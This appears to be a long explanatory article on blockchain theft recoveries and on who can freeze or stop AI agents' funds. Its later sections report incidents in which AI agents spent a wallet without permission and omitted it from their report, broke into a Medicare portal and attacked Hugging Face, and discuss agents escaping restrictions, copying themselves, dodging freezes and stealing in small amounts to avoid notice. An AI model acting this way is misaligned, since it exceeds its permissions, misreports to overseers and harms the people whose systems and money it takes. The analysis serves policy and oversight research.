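Even a month's delay might not have helped Bybit, since Ethereum's users had unlimited time in the Parity case and still did nothing. Bybit's ether was out of reach and there was little will to retrieve it, so the case does not show whether either problem alone would have prevented a rescue.

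### How Gnosis Chain made its own delay

On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a decentralised exchange, and took about $128 million from its pools on several blockchains. According to Yellow's *Gnosis Chain Hard Fork Recovers $9.4M From November Balancer Exploit*, four security firms had audited the code eleven times in total. About $9.4 million of the stolen money was on Gnosis Chain, which has its own validators and its own token, GNO.

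Nothing in Balancer's code held the money in place, so the validators used a soft fork to do so. HODL FM reports that they adopted it immediately and that it blacklisted the attacker's address. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* describes it as restricting movements across bridges. Under either account, the attacker still had the tokens but would have been unable to move them to another chain.

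Developers in 2016 had wanted to do the same thing, but their soft fork failed because miners would have had to run a transaction to learn whether it touched The DAO. The difference may be that The DAO's stolen ether was in smart contracts, which a transaction could reach indirectly through any number of other contracts. An ordinary account can send money only with its owner's signature, and the sender of each transaction is visible before anyone runs it. Validators can therefore reject a blacklisted sender's transactions with almost no work, so an attacker cannot flood them with free computation.

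A thief can escape this kind of blacklist by moving the money to a new account before the freeze, unless the validators keep updating their list. The blacklist can also fail if the thief has already given another contract permission to spend the tokens.

The freeze gave Gnosis more time than The DAO's code had given Ethereum's developers, who had to fork within 34 days to avoid complications. On 12 December Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced a hard fork to return the funds. It took effect on 22 December, 49 days after the theft, and the Gnosis validators could have taken another month without losing anything.

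Validators still had to agree, and DL News reports that a majority updated their software before the deadline. They also had a strong reason to follow the majority. Schommers warned that computers that failed to do so "will get penalized", and Yellow lists possible penalties from suspended rewards to the loss of part of a validator's deposit. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) reports that Gnosis was still urging the remaining validators to upgrade a day after the fork.

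In 2016, miners who disliked the DAO fork could use the same machines to mine the old chain and earn almost as much. A validator's deposit is on the chain itself, so refusing to follow the majority costs more. The high turnout on Gnosis Chain is therefore even weaker evidence of what people wanted than the fact that 85 percent of miners followed the DAO fork.

The argument over this fork resembled the one over the DAO fork in 2016. Lefteris Karapetsas, who had been Slock.it's lead technical engineer in 2016, supported the new fork and wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". A forum user called TheVoidFreak wanted a strict framework for such decisions first. Ignas, who runs a decentralised finance studio, said that the damage to immutability was "already done" because the soft fork had taken place.

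Ignas has a point, because once validators have shown that they can freeze money someone holds, returning it to its owners reveals no new power. The freeze was also the decision that people had the least time to discuss. Schommers himself seemed uneasy about it, and wrote that validators should eventually be unable to censor transactions at all. If Gnosis achieves that, validators will not be able to repeat this rescue.

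The money on Gnosis Chain was a small part of the total loss. Yellow reports that friendly hackers recovered about $28 million across all the affected chains, including about $19 million recovered by StakeWise, a staking service. Even with the $9.4 million from Gnosis Chain added to that, about $90 million was still missing.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a layer 2, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and periodically submits a compressed record of them to Ethereum. Layer 2s depend on smart contracts on Ethereum that some people can change. On Arbitrum, any nine of the twelve members of a Security Council can change them immediately in an emergency.

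The council first used this power on stolen funds in April 2026. On 18 April, attackers targeted Kelp DAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, explains that Kelp's bridge between blockchains relied on a single verifier. The attackers got the verifier to approve a false message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. They then used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lending services.

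About 30,766 of the ether, worth $71 million, was in one account on Arbitrum. Only the attackers had its private key, but the council moved the ether anyway. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how:

1. The council added a function to the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The new function could send a message that appeared to come from any account.
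2. It sent one that appeared to come from the attackers' account and transferred the ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders could unlock.
3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps took place in a single Ethereum transaction. Nobody else had to install new software or choose a chain, and Travers Smith notes that Arbitrum had no downtime and no split. The intervention required nine signatures, whereas the 2016 fork required most of Ethereum's miners.

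The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, two to three days after the theft. Arbitrum's own notice gives the date as 21 April, which must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) was already online an hour after the time The Defiant gives.

Twelve people still needed much of that time to decide. One council member spoke of "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Law enforcement also provided information about the attackers' identities.

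After the freeze on Arbitrum, the attackers began moving other stolen funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin, according to the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, quoted in The Defiant. The thieves, the exploit and the days available to respond were the same for both sets of funds, but only Arbitrum had a council that could act. The comparison is imperfect because the freeze may have prompted the thieves to move the remaining funds faster.

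Arbitrum's users mostly welcomed the freeze, but several worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield, a commenter on its forum, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money. Others asked for published criteria for freezes and wanted to know whether officials could request one. Todd had the same worry about Ethereum's developers ten years earlier. Travers Smith adds that investigators may trace funds to the wrong account, which could lead a council to take an innocent person's money.

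### Who owns the frozen ether?

The council needed less than three days to freeze the ether, but after three weeks nobody had settled who should get it. On 25 April, Aave Labs and several other companies proposed sending it to a fund for people who had lost money. Arbitrum's token holders approved this in a first vote, with 90.96 percent in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* reports that a three-day delay and a binding vote of at least 14 days still had to follow.

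Other claimants had appeared by then. On 1 May, a law firm served Arbitrum with a notice not to move the ether. The firm's clients held unpaid court judgments against North Korea, and investigators linked the Kelp theft to North Korean hackers. The clients wanted the ether to go towards the debt.

According to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), an amended proposal from 11 May, Aave asked a federal court in New York to cancel the notice. The judge let the token holders vote on sending the ether to Aave, but the restriction would go with it, as yyctrader also reported in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Aave could hold the ether but not spend it or give it to anyone. The court had not yet decided whether the victims of the theft could have it.

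The DAO's refund was far simpler because the token register listed what each address could claim. In the Kelp case, the attackers had borrowed the ether from lenders against worthless tokens, so the losses fell on several groups. The freeze also gave outsiders with judgments against North Korea something to claim, since they could not have served a notice on ether that the thieves had already turned into bitcoin.

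### The Binance theft

The largest theft of cryptocurrency so far happened on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, a Ukrainian summary of Binance's first report, reports that the attackers took 233 million XRP, the currency of another blockchain, in the four minutes between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. Binance noticed the large transfers and began to investigate while more money was leaving.

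Binance stopped withdrawals, but the theft continued. The attackers had used the exchange's signing system to record permissions on Ethereum that let their smart contract spend from Binance's wallet without any further use of Binance's systems. Binance's staff had to write special transactions to cancel these permissions, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

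By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. According to The Block's *Binance* (2026), companies that issue dollar tokens accounted for most of this. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's council also acted again on 30 October, using the same method to take 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, from one of the attackers' accounts. These were worth about $31 million at the prices on the page. Basis Desk publishes articles written by AI under a human editor, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

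The funds the thieves kept soon became much harder to reach. Asianet Newsable's *FBI Confirms North Korea Stole Over $6B In Record Crypto Heist* (2026) reports that the thieves were converting them mainly into ether, and that the FBI asked exchanges and the operators of blockchain computers to block the thieves' addresses. Radar Digital's *Binance obtains US$ 6.5 billion court order via blockchain* (2026) reports that by 19 November lawyers had linked 26,000 addresses on eleven networks to the theft.

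On 1 December a court in Abu Dhabi approved a six-week deadline for people holding the stolen assets to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) put the total recovered or frozen by then at $2.86 billion, almost the same as four weeks earlier. Cryptocurrency prices fell over those four weeks, which may hide some later recoveries or freezes. Even so, most of the freezing seems to have happened within five days.

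The theft is also the best test since 2016 of whether a very large loss would lead Ethereum's users to act. At early November prices, $6.34 billion would have bought about 2.3 percent of all ether, half the share the DAO attacker took. Yet the reported freezes came from companies and Arbitrum's council, not from a change to Ethereum.

This is only a rough test. The theft was spread across 192 kinds of asset, so no single community had lost 2.3 percent of its own currency. Binance also promised to cover the loss, so its customers had little reason to ask for a fork.

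### The cases side by side

The table gives shares of all ether, except for Gnosis Chain, where the stolen assets were tokens from Balancer's pools. They were worth about 3 percent of GNO's market value.

| Case | Amount | Share of the chain's currency | Did the funds stay put? | Who could act | Outcome | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.64 million ether | 4.5% | Yes, because of the fund's code | Most of the network | Returned | 33 |
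| Parity, 2017 | 513,774 ether | 0.5% | Yes, permanently | Most of the network | Still stuck | None |
| Bybit, 2025 | 401,000 ether | 0.3% | No | Most of the network | No intervention on Ethereum | None |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4 million | Not comparable | Yes, because of a freeze | Most validators | Returned | 49 |
| Arbitrum after Kelp, 2026 | 30,766 ether | 0.03% | Long enough for a freeze | Nine of twelve council members | Frozen, with ownership in dispute in May | 2 to 3, for the freeze |
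| Arbitrum after Binance, 2026 | 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB | 0.007%, counting only the ether | Long enough for a freeze | Nine of twelve council members | Frozen | About 1, for the freeze |

### Which conditions can people replace?

A fast freeze can replace the built-in delay, as the developers in 2016 had hoped, and postpone the decision about who should have the money. That decision took another seven weeks on Gnosis Chain, and in the Kelp case a court was still considering it.

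Someone must still be able to impose the freeze before the thief moves the funds. Gnosis had validators who could coordinate quickly, and Arbitrum had a council with the power to rewrite a contract. Ethereum has no such council. Most of its validators would have to enforce a blacklist, while the thief could move the funds to another account in seconds.

Sometimes the thief's own actions leave time for a recovery. After the theft of $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022, some of the stolen assets ended up in vaults run by Oasis, a financial application. Travers Smith reports that in 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to recover those assets by using a known weakness in its own code. This was still possible about a year after the theft because the thief had put the assets where someone else could reach them.

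The later cases also suggest that a rescue does not need to involve a large share of the currency. The council froze 0.03 percent of all ether in April and even less in October. But nobody else had to change anything for the council to act. A hard fork on Ethereum requires much more effort from many more people, and the only one that ever returned stolen money involved The DAO. A large share may still be necessary for a hard fork.

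A small, concentrated community is harder to do without. Every successful intervention came from a group that could decide within days or weeks, though the group could be a formal council instead of an informal circle of developers and pool operators. But being able to decide quickly did not guarantee a rescue. Ethereum's developers were still a fairly small group in 2018, but those who supported EIP-999 could not persuade enough of the others.

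People could tell what had gone wrong in all of these cases, so none of them can show whether a rescue is possible without a single, identifiable exploit. An identifiable cause is not sufficient, since nobody intervened in two of the cases on Ethereum. But it may well be necessary, because it is hard to imagine nine council members signing away someone's ether while they still disagreed about whether that person had stolen it.

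### How far can six cases go?

Six cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and they are not a random sample. Thefts get news coverage when they are very large or when somebody responds in an unusual way, so this list probably contains too many rescues. Most thefts are more like the one from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. On 1 April 2026 attackers emptied its vaults of about $285 million in twelve minutes, according to Travers Smith, and quickly moved the money to Ethereum and laundered it.

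Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Opponents of EIP-999 had seen the 2016 split, and 0xResearch cited Parity as a reason to expect no help for Bybit. Arbitrum's council had its method ready in October because that method had worked in April. Each decision changed what people expected the next time, so the later refusals on Ethereum partly followed from the earlier ones.

These problems leave only a modest pattern, which is that no one in the six cases took back money after it had dispersed. A rescue that recovered dispersed money without harming honest holders would be a counterexample.

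How long stolen money stays recoverable also depends on what thieves learn from earlier recoveries. After April 2026, anyone could read how the council had taken ether from an account without its key, which gave thieves a good reason to move money off Arbitrum quickly. Six months later, the Binance attackers still lost 8,425 ether because they left it there too long.

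## How do AI agents hold funds, and who can stop a payment?

Who can stop an AI agent's payment depends on who controls the key to its funds and which asset it holds. If a company keeps the key, the company can refuse to sign. If the agent's own software holds the key, nobody may be able to stop an ether payment, but the issuer of a dollar token can still freeze that token. Agents mostly pay in dollar tokens, so a single company can often freeze an agent's funds, whereas intervening in the DAO's funds in 2016 required most of Ethereum's miners.

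### Four ways to hold the funds

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper that classifies projects combining AI and blockchains, distinguishes agents that only give advice, agents that make payments within set limits, and agents that manage their own money and sign without human approval. Only the last two kinds hold funds. How much freedom they have in practice depends on which of four main arrangements they use to hold the money.

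In the first, a company keeps the key and the agent asks it to pay. Suppose Maria wants an agent to buy data for her business:

1. Maria opens a wallet with the company, puts in $1,000 and sets rules, such as a limit of $50 a day and a list of ten approved sellers.
2. The agent chooses a purchase and sends the company a payment request.
3. The company's software checks the request against Maria's rules.
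4. If the request passes, the company signs the payment and sends it to the blockchain.

The company can refuse at step 3, and Maria can tighten the rules or cut the agent off. Most deployed agents have spending limits or a list of permitted actions, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an article from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The list of sellers matters as much as the daily limit, because anyone, including an agent, can create an account without permission. If Maria's rules allowed payments to any address, the agent could move $50 a day to an account that neither she nor the company controlled.

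In the second arrangement, the operator (whoever runs the agent) stores the key where the agent's software can use it. The agent signs each payment itself and sends it straight to the network. Validators check the signature and the fee, but not whether the owner would have approved the payment. The operator may have written a spending limit into the agent's instructions, but that limit works only if the agent follows it.

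The operator can still read the key, and so can move the money somewhere safe or shut the agent down. A thief who copies the key can also take the money, even after the operator shuts down the agent's server. Wu cites a January 2026 study that lists key theft among the main risks, along with people tricking agents or feeding them false data.

The third arrangement seals the key in protected hardware. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the research consortium IC3, describe trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that can hide a program and its data even from the machine's owner. An agent could use one like this:

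1. The operator loads the agent's program into the protected hardware.
2. The program creates a key there, and the key never leaves.
3. The hardware issues a certificate identifying the program that is running.
4. People check the certificate and send money to the program's address.

From then on, only the program can sign. The operator cannot steal the money, but also cannot rescue it if the agent starts making bad payments. Unplugging the machine stops the payments, but if the key has no backup, the money is stuck, much like the ether in Parity's broken wallets.

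Users of sealed hardware must trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the hardware's secret key, and researchers may find flaws in the design. The certificate shows only which program is running, so people still have to work out whether that program is safe.

In the fourth arrangement, a smart contract holds the money and the agent has the key to an account that can give the contract instructions. The contract's code can enforce a daily limit, require a person's signature on large payments, or delay those payments by a week, much as The DAO's contract made its investors wait. It can also name someone who may pause payments, but an agent that writes its own contract doesn't have to name anyone.

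Allen and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, together with circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions if its spending suddenly speeds up. They doubt that bad reviews or a poor reputation could replace these controls, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done the damage.

One large platform, Virtuals, already uses contract accounts. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of AI trading agents, reports that people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025 and that the platform ties each agent's account to a unique token. Under the standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the token controls the account. The ledger therefore shows who could overrule the agent, but only as an address.

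### What an issuer can freeze

Unlike ether, dollar tokens, usually called stablecoins, have issuers. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains that each token's smart contract includes a blacklist controlled by the issuer. Once the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects any attempt to send the token from it. The holder still has the key and can spend ether or other tokens from the same address.

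An issuer can freeze tokens without the holder's key, so a freeze works the same way in all four arrangements. Once Circle blacklists an agent's address, the agent can't send USDC from it, even if the agent runs in sealed hardware and its operator can't move the funds.

The Binance theft of October 2026 produced the largest set of freezes so far. Daodu gives these figures from the first day or so:

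| Issuer | Token | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | USDT | About $1.57 billion |
| Circle | USDC | More than $800 million |
| Ripple | RLUSD | About $40 million |
| World Liberty Financial | USD1 | $27 million |

These add up to about $2.44 billion. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* gives a higher total of $2.67 billion from TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency. TRM also estimated that the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. No company could freeze those coins in the thieves' own accounts.

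The freezes worked only because the thieves still had the tokens. Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026) reports that a blockchain investigator known as Spreek saw some of the wallets selling USDT on decentralised exchanges. Once a thief has swapped USDT for ether, Tether can freeze only the USDT, which the buyer now holds. An agent that expected a freeze could make the same swap.

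Freezing tokens does not return them, but Tether can issue new tokens to the rightful owner to replace the frozen ones. According to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026), which summarises Tether's announcement, the company has frozen more than 7 billion USDT but helped return only about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement. Some of the rest is recent or belongs to people under sanctions, so it may never be returned.

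Stablecoin issuers now routinely receive the kind of official requests that Todd feared in 2016. Tether reports working with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, and in April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses, acting on information from American officials. Daodu warns that an issuer may also blacklist someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private trade.

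The next table combines the four arrangements with the two kinds of asset. It leaves out interventions by a blockchain's validators or by a body such as Arbitrum's council.

| Who can stop a payment? | Ether | USDC or USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Company wallet | The company | The company or the issuer |
| Key in the agent's software | Nobody, unless the operator shuts the agent down first | The operator in the same way, or the issuer |
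| Key in sealed hardware | Nobody, unless the operator unplugs the machine first | The operator in the same way, or the issuer |
| Smart contract | Anyone the code allows to block payments | Anyone the code allows, or the issuer |

Agents seem to pay mostly in stablecoins, which are easier to stop than bitcoin. Wu says stablecoins, particularly USDC, dominate agents' payments because agents need predictable prices. They might prefer bitcoin for savings. Wu cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank focused on Bitcoin, which gave 36 language models 9,000 hypothetical decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for 53 percent of payments but bitcoin for 79 percent of long-term savings. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what agents would do with real money, but an agent that did save this way would hold most of its savings in an asset that no issuer could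 freeze.

### Can an account "never be frozen"?

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that cryptocurrency lets AI agents do harm in ways a bank account would not. They base this on four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government controls the network. Immutability means that nobody can alter a recorded transaction or a published contract. Pseudonymity means that the ledger identifies accounts by address instead of name. Trustless transactions let strangers deal with each other safely, because a contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions.

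Marino and Juels trace three kinds of harm to these properties and illustrate them with one example, in which an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract.

| Harm | Main property behind it | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sovereignty and immutability | Nobody can remove the contract, which may keep drawing in victims after the agent has stopped |
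| Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Investigators struggle to trace the scheme to the agent, so they cannot shut the agent down |
| Automaticity | Trustless transactions | The agent uses the proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime, and a second contract pays whoever commits it |

The autonomy argument relies on Marino and Juels's claim that on a blockchain "accounts can never be frozen, transactions cannot be halted or reversed". If that were true, nobody could recover AI-held funds without the agent's key.

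The paper itself contains the counterexamples. Its section on pseudonymity notes that stablecoin contracts allow issuers to freeze or confiscate funds. It later suggests that issuers could use this power on agents, for instance by asking for a biometric check from a human before allowing an unusual payment. Under "Alternate views", it concedes that a blockchain rollback "has occurred at least once on Ethereum".

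The passage doesn't name The DAO, but it almost certainly refers to the 2016 fork. That fork was a stronger exception than a rollback because it affected only selected accounts.

"Never" is therefore wrong, especially for the tokens that agents use most. But no single institution can freeze ether on Ethereum itself, whereas a bank can freeze an account without asking its other customers to install new software.

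Marino and Juels also counter that criminals still launder plenty of money through stablecoins. This suggests that issuers often fail to find the right addresses in time, but it does not show that they lack the power to act once they find them.

Pseudonymity also hinders a freeze less than an arrest, because an issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them, as long as it has the address. Tether says it froze the Binance thieves' tokens within 30 minutes, before the FBI had blamed anyone. Pseudonymity is a bigger problem when nobody has noticed a crime. Marino and Juels give the example of a rogue agent that raises money through ordinary trading, which would look like everyone else's.

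They recommend spending limits, payments that need a second signature and kill switches for contracts, and they note that people often have to set these up before an agent gets access to money. This works if a developer gives the agent a wallet, but an agent could also learn to use a blockchain without help by writing its own tools. It would then have its own key from the start, and no company or owner would have set any limits.

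### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this as a common misconception about AI and cryptocurrency. Their survey is more careful about what a wallet adds than Juels and Marino's paper, though the two are not independent because Juels co-edited the survey.

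The survey distinguishes intelligence autonomy from execution autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, while smart contracts have execution autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds neither kind, because the wallet doesn't make the agent more intelligent and its operator can still switch off the server.

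A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for a person to approve, though ordinary banks and card companies can offer that as well. An operator who can no longer stop a payment may still be able to limit further losses by stopping the agent from making the next one.

The same survey warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, from 2025, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but could not finish the process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Newer models may do better.

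To become unstoppable, an agent needs somewhere to run that no one person can switch off, and a wallet helps by letting it pay for hosting. Marino and Juels describe one possible place, Oasis, a blockchain made up of machines with protected hardware. Oasis has a partnership with the agent software ElizaOS that lets developers run agents on its network. If such a network can restart an agent on another machine, unplugging one machine does not stop the agent.

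In that case, a freeze might stop an agent when its off switch no longer works. If Circle blacklisted its address, an agent that pays for its servers in USDC could not pay its next bill, though one that pays in ether could carry on. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably find and shut down an agent on a network where nobody has the authority to intervene.

### How much do agents hold now?

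Nobody has published a reliable total for AI-held funds. Wu says the amount of agent activity still needs to be measured independently. Marino and Juels cite an estimate of a million agents using blockchains and a forecast of a trillion by 2040, but the forecast comes from Tether's chief executive, whose company would benefit if it came true.

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many are in use. *Web3 x AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, updated October 2026) counted 530,266 registrations under ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of agents. It also counted 432,913 payments on Base, a layer 2 popular with agents, through x402, a system that lets software pay websites automatically. That is fewer than one payment per registration, although the registrations cover 16 blockchains and the payments only one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which examined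 the same standard on three blockchains up to May, also found far more registrations than agents in actual use.

Many AI agent projects sell their own token, and the tokens' market value exaggerates the agents' funds even more. A token's market value is what investors would pay for all the tokens, not what the agent can spend. The combined value of AI agent tokens once exceeded $3 billion. According to Yu and colleagues, the token of the best-known project, Eliza, reached a market value of $2.7 billion, while the fund Eliza traded with never held more than about $23 million. By the end of November 2025, the fund held $138,957.

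It helps to separate the money that people give to agents from the money that agents earn and the money that they take.

Most of the money that AI agents are known to hold was given to them. Yu and colleagues, from Pantera Capital (an investment firm), Stanford, IC3 and Ava Labs (a blockchain company), chose ten prominent projects from more than 1,900 labelled as AI. Five only gave advice or simulated trades, and two put users' money into passive strategies such as lending it for interest. One of those two, Giza, managed about $6.9 million across 30,000 agents.

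Only three of the ten projects actively traded a shared pool of money, and Yu and colleagues could not confirm that an AI was making those trades. The ledger shows that the right key was used, but not whether a program or a person used it. The developers they interviewed also said that few agents could do advanced trading without human help. The survey dates from 2025 and the ten projects are not a random sample, but the result is a good reason to doubt a project's own description of its agent.

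A trial in early 2026 provides clearer evidence of agents spending real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, in which users funded 3,505 agents with more than 5,000 ether. Users could adjust settings and describe a strategy, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. Over 21 days, the agents traded about $20 million. Software checked each trade against set rules before submitting it, and 99.9 percent of the submitted trades that met the rules went through. In testing before launch, some agents had invented trading rules.

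Barton and colleagues built the system they describe, so these are a company's figures about its own product. The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a later paper on the same trial. The average agent had about 1.4 ether, and all of them together had roughly one seven-hundredth of what the DAO attacker took.

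There is much less evidence of agents earning money. *Toward Web 4.0* places self-sustaining agents, which would pay their running costs from their income, in one of the emptiest parts of its classification. Shen and colleagues conclude that economic activity through the new agent standards "remains limited".

Truth Terminal, the most famous agent to earn money, earned only part of its holding. Someone gave it a wallet containing a memecoin, GOAT. The holding rose to more than $1 million, and much of the gain came from the agent's own promotion of the coin online. Yu and colleagues later listed only $17,485 under its management, though that may not include all of its wallets.

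On agents taking money, Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents designed attacks on a test set of smart contracts. The attacks would have extracted more than $4.6 million. Nobody lost money, but the agents used general-purpose models with no special training in attacking contracts.

Where an agent's money came from affects who can stop the agent from spending it. An owner who gives an agent money can choose a company wallet or a contract that limits spending. When an agent earns money, the customer sends it to whatever address the agent provides, and the owner's limits apply only if that address belongs to the restricted wallet. An agent that steals money can send it to an account it has just created, where the owner's spending rules don't apply. If the operator can't recover that account's key, only an issuer or the blockchain's community can still stop the money from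 moving.

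## Would an AI agent's funds leave time to act?

If an AI agent held stolen ether in an ordinary account, people would almost certainly have too little time for a rescue like the one in 2016. The agent could move the ether again within about twelve seconds, whereas the DAO fork took 33 days. People would have longer if the agent waited, if it held stablecoins that an issuer was ready to freeze, or if someone had already put the money behind a compulsory delay.

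### Twelve seconds instead of 34 days

The DAO's code kept the attacker from moving the stolen ether to a new contract for 34 days. An ordinary account has no such rule, so whoever has the key can sign a new payment as soon as the money arrives. Ethereum's validators add a block about every twelve seconds, or 7,200 a day. In 33 days they add about 237,600 blocks, and an agent could move the money in any of them.

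Sometimes there isn't even a gap of one block in which to act, because a single transaction can call several smart contracts in a row. An agent could take ether from a lending contract, exchange it for another currency and pay the proceeds into a new account, all in the same transaction.

A block normally becomes final after about a quarter of an hour. Until then, validators could in principle replace a block that contains a theft, but most of them would have to agree within minutes. Replacing the block might also cancel other people's payments. A state change like the one in 2016 does not depend on finality, because it does not alter past blocks.

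Finality matters more at exchanges. A cautious exchange waits until a deposit is final before letting the customer trade, which gives its staff about 15 minutes to recognise stolen coins. The *H1 2025 Crypto Hacks Report* by Global Ledger, which sells tracing software, puts the time compliance teams have to react at 10 to 15 minutes. Marino and Juels also see exchanges and similar services as the places where someone can still exert control, but warn that an agent could learn to use those with weak checks.

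### When did people find out?

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to discover what an agent has done. All involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

On 26 June, an OpenAI model was working on a trading app that ran on Sepolia, a public test version of Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model paid fees from a wallet it had no permission to use and left this out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, while auditing old runs.

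Eight days before the wallet incident, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date as 18 June, citing the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, though it was already 19 June in Australia. Drawing on documents that a minister released to parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September.

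The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says that its monitoring software flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that its staff connected this to the attack the next day. The company admits that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
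| Spent test tokens without permission | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days |
| Broke into the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to about 8 weeks |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. People could return stolen money without knowing who took it, as with The DAO, but they need to know whose agent it is to switch it off.

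Switching off an agent can also take a while, and any copy that still has the key can move the money. OpenAI stopped the evaluations behind the attack soon after investigating the alert, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. It then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

A warning also doesn't help until somebody acts on it. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, five days and 15 hours after the email arrived. Ethereum adds about 40,000 blocks in that time. The agency's own systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

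These delays are a poor guide to how quickly people would notice a large theft. Anyone could have seen the payment on Sepolia's public ledger during those 91 days, but the test tokens had little value and probably nobody was watching the wallet. When someone drains $100 million, the owners, tracing companies and amateur investigators all have reasons to look. People noticed the attack on The DAO while it was still running, and Binance's staff noticed the attack on Binance while money was still leaving.

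An agent could avoid this attention by keeping each theft small. If it took $20 a day from each of 1,000 people and nobody noticed for 91 days, it would have $1.82 million, although each victim would have lost only $1,820.

The three cases also come from one company, and they are only the ones that people have found and made public. Some undiscovered incidents may already have lasted longer than 91 days. But Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI has since started monitoring all model activity and alerting security staff immediately if a model goes online without permission, so a similar case might now be discovered much sooner.

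### How fast do human thieves move money?

Human thieves provide a benchmark for how fast funds can be dispersed. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) traced 255 hacks from 2025, which caused $4.04 billion in total losses. It timed how long the thieves took to move the money out of the first account, and then how long they took to get it to an exchange or a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from.

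| Time since the hack | Fastest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First movement of the money | 2 seconds | About 17 hours |
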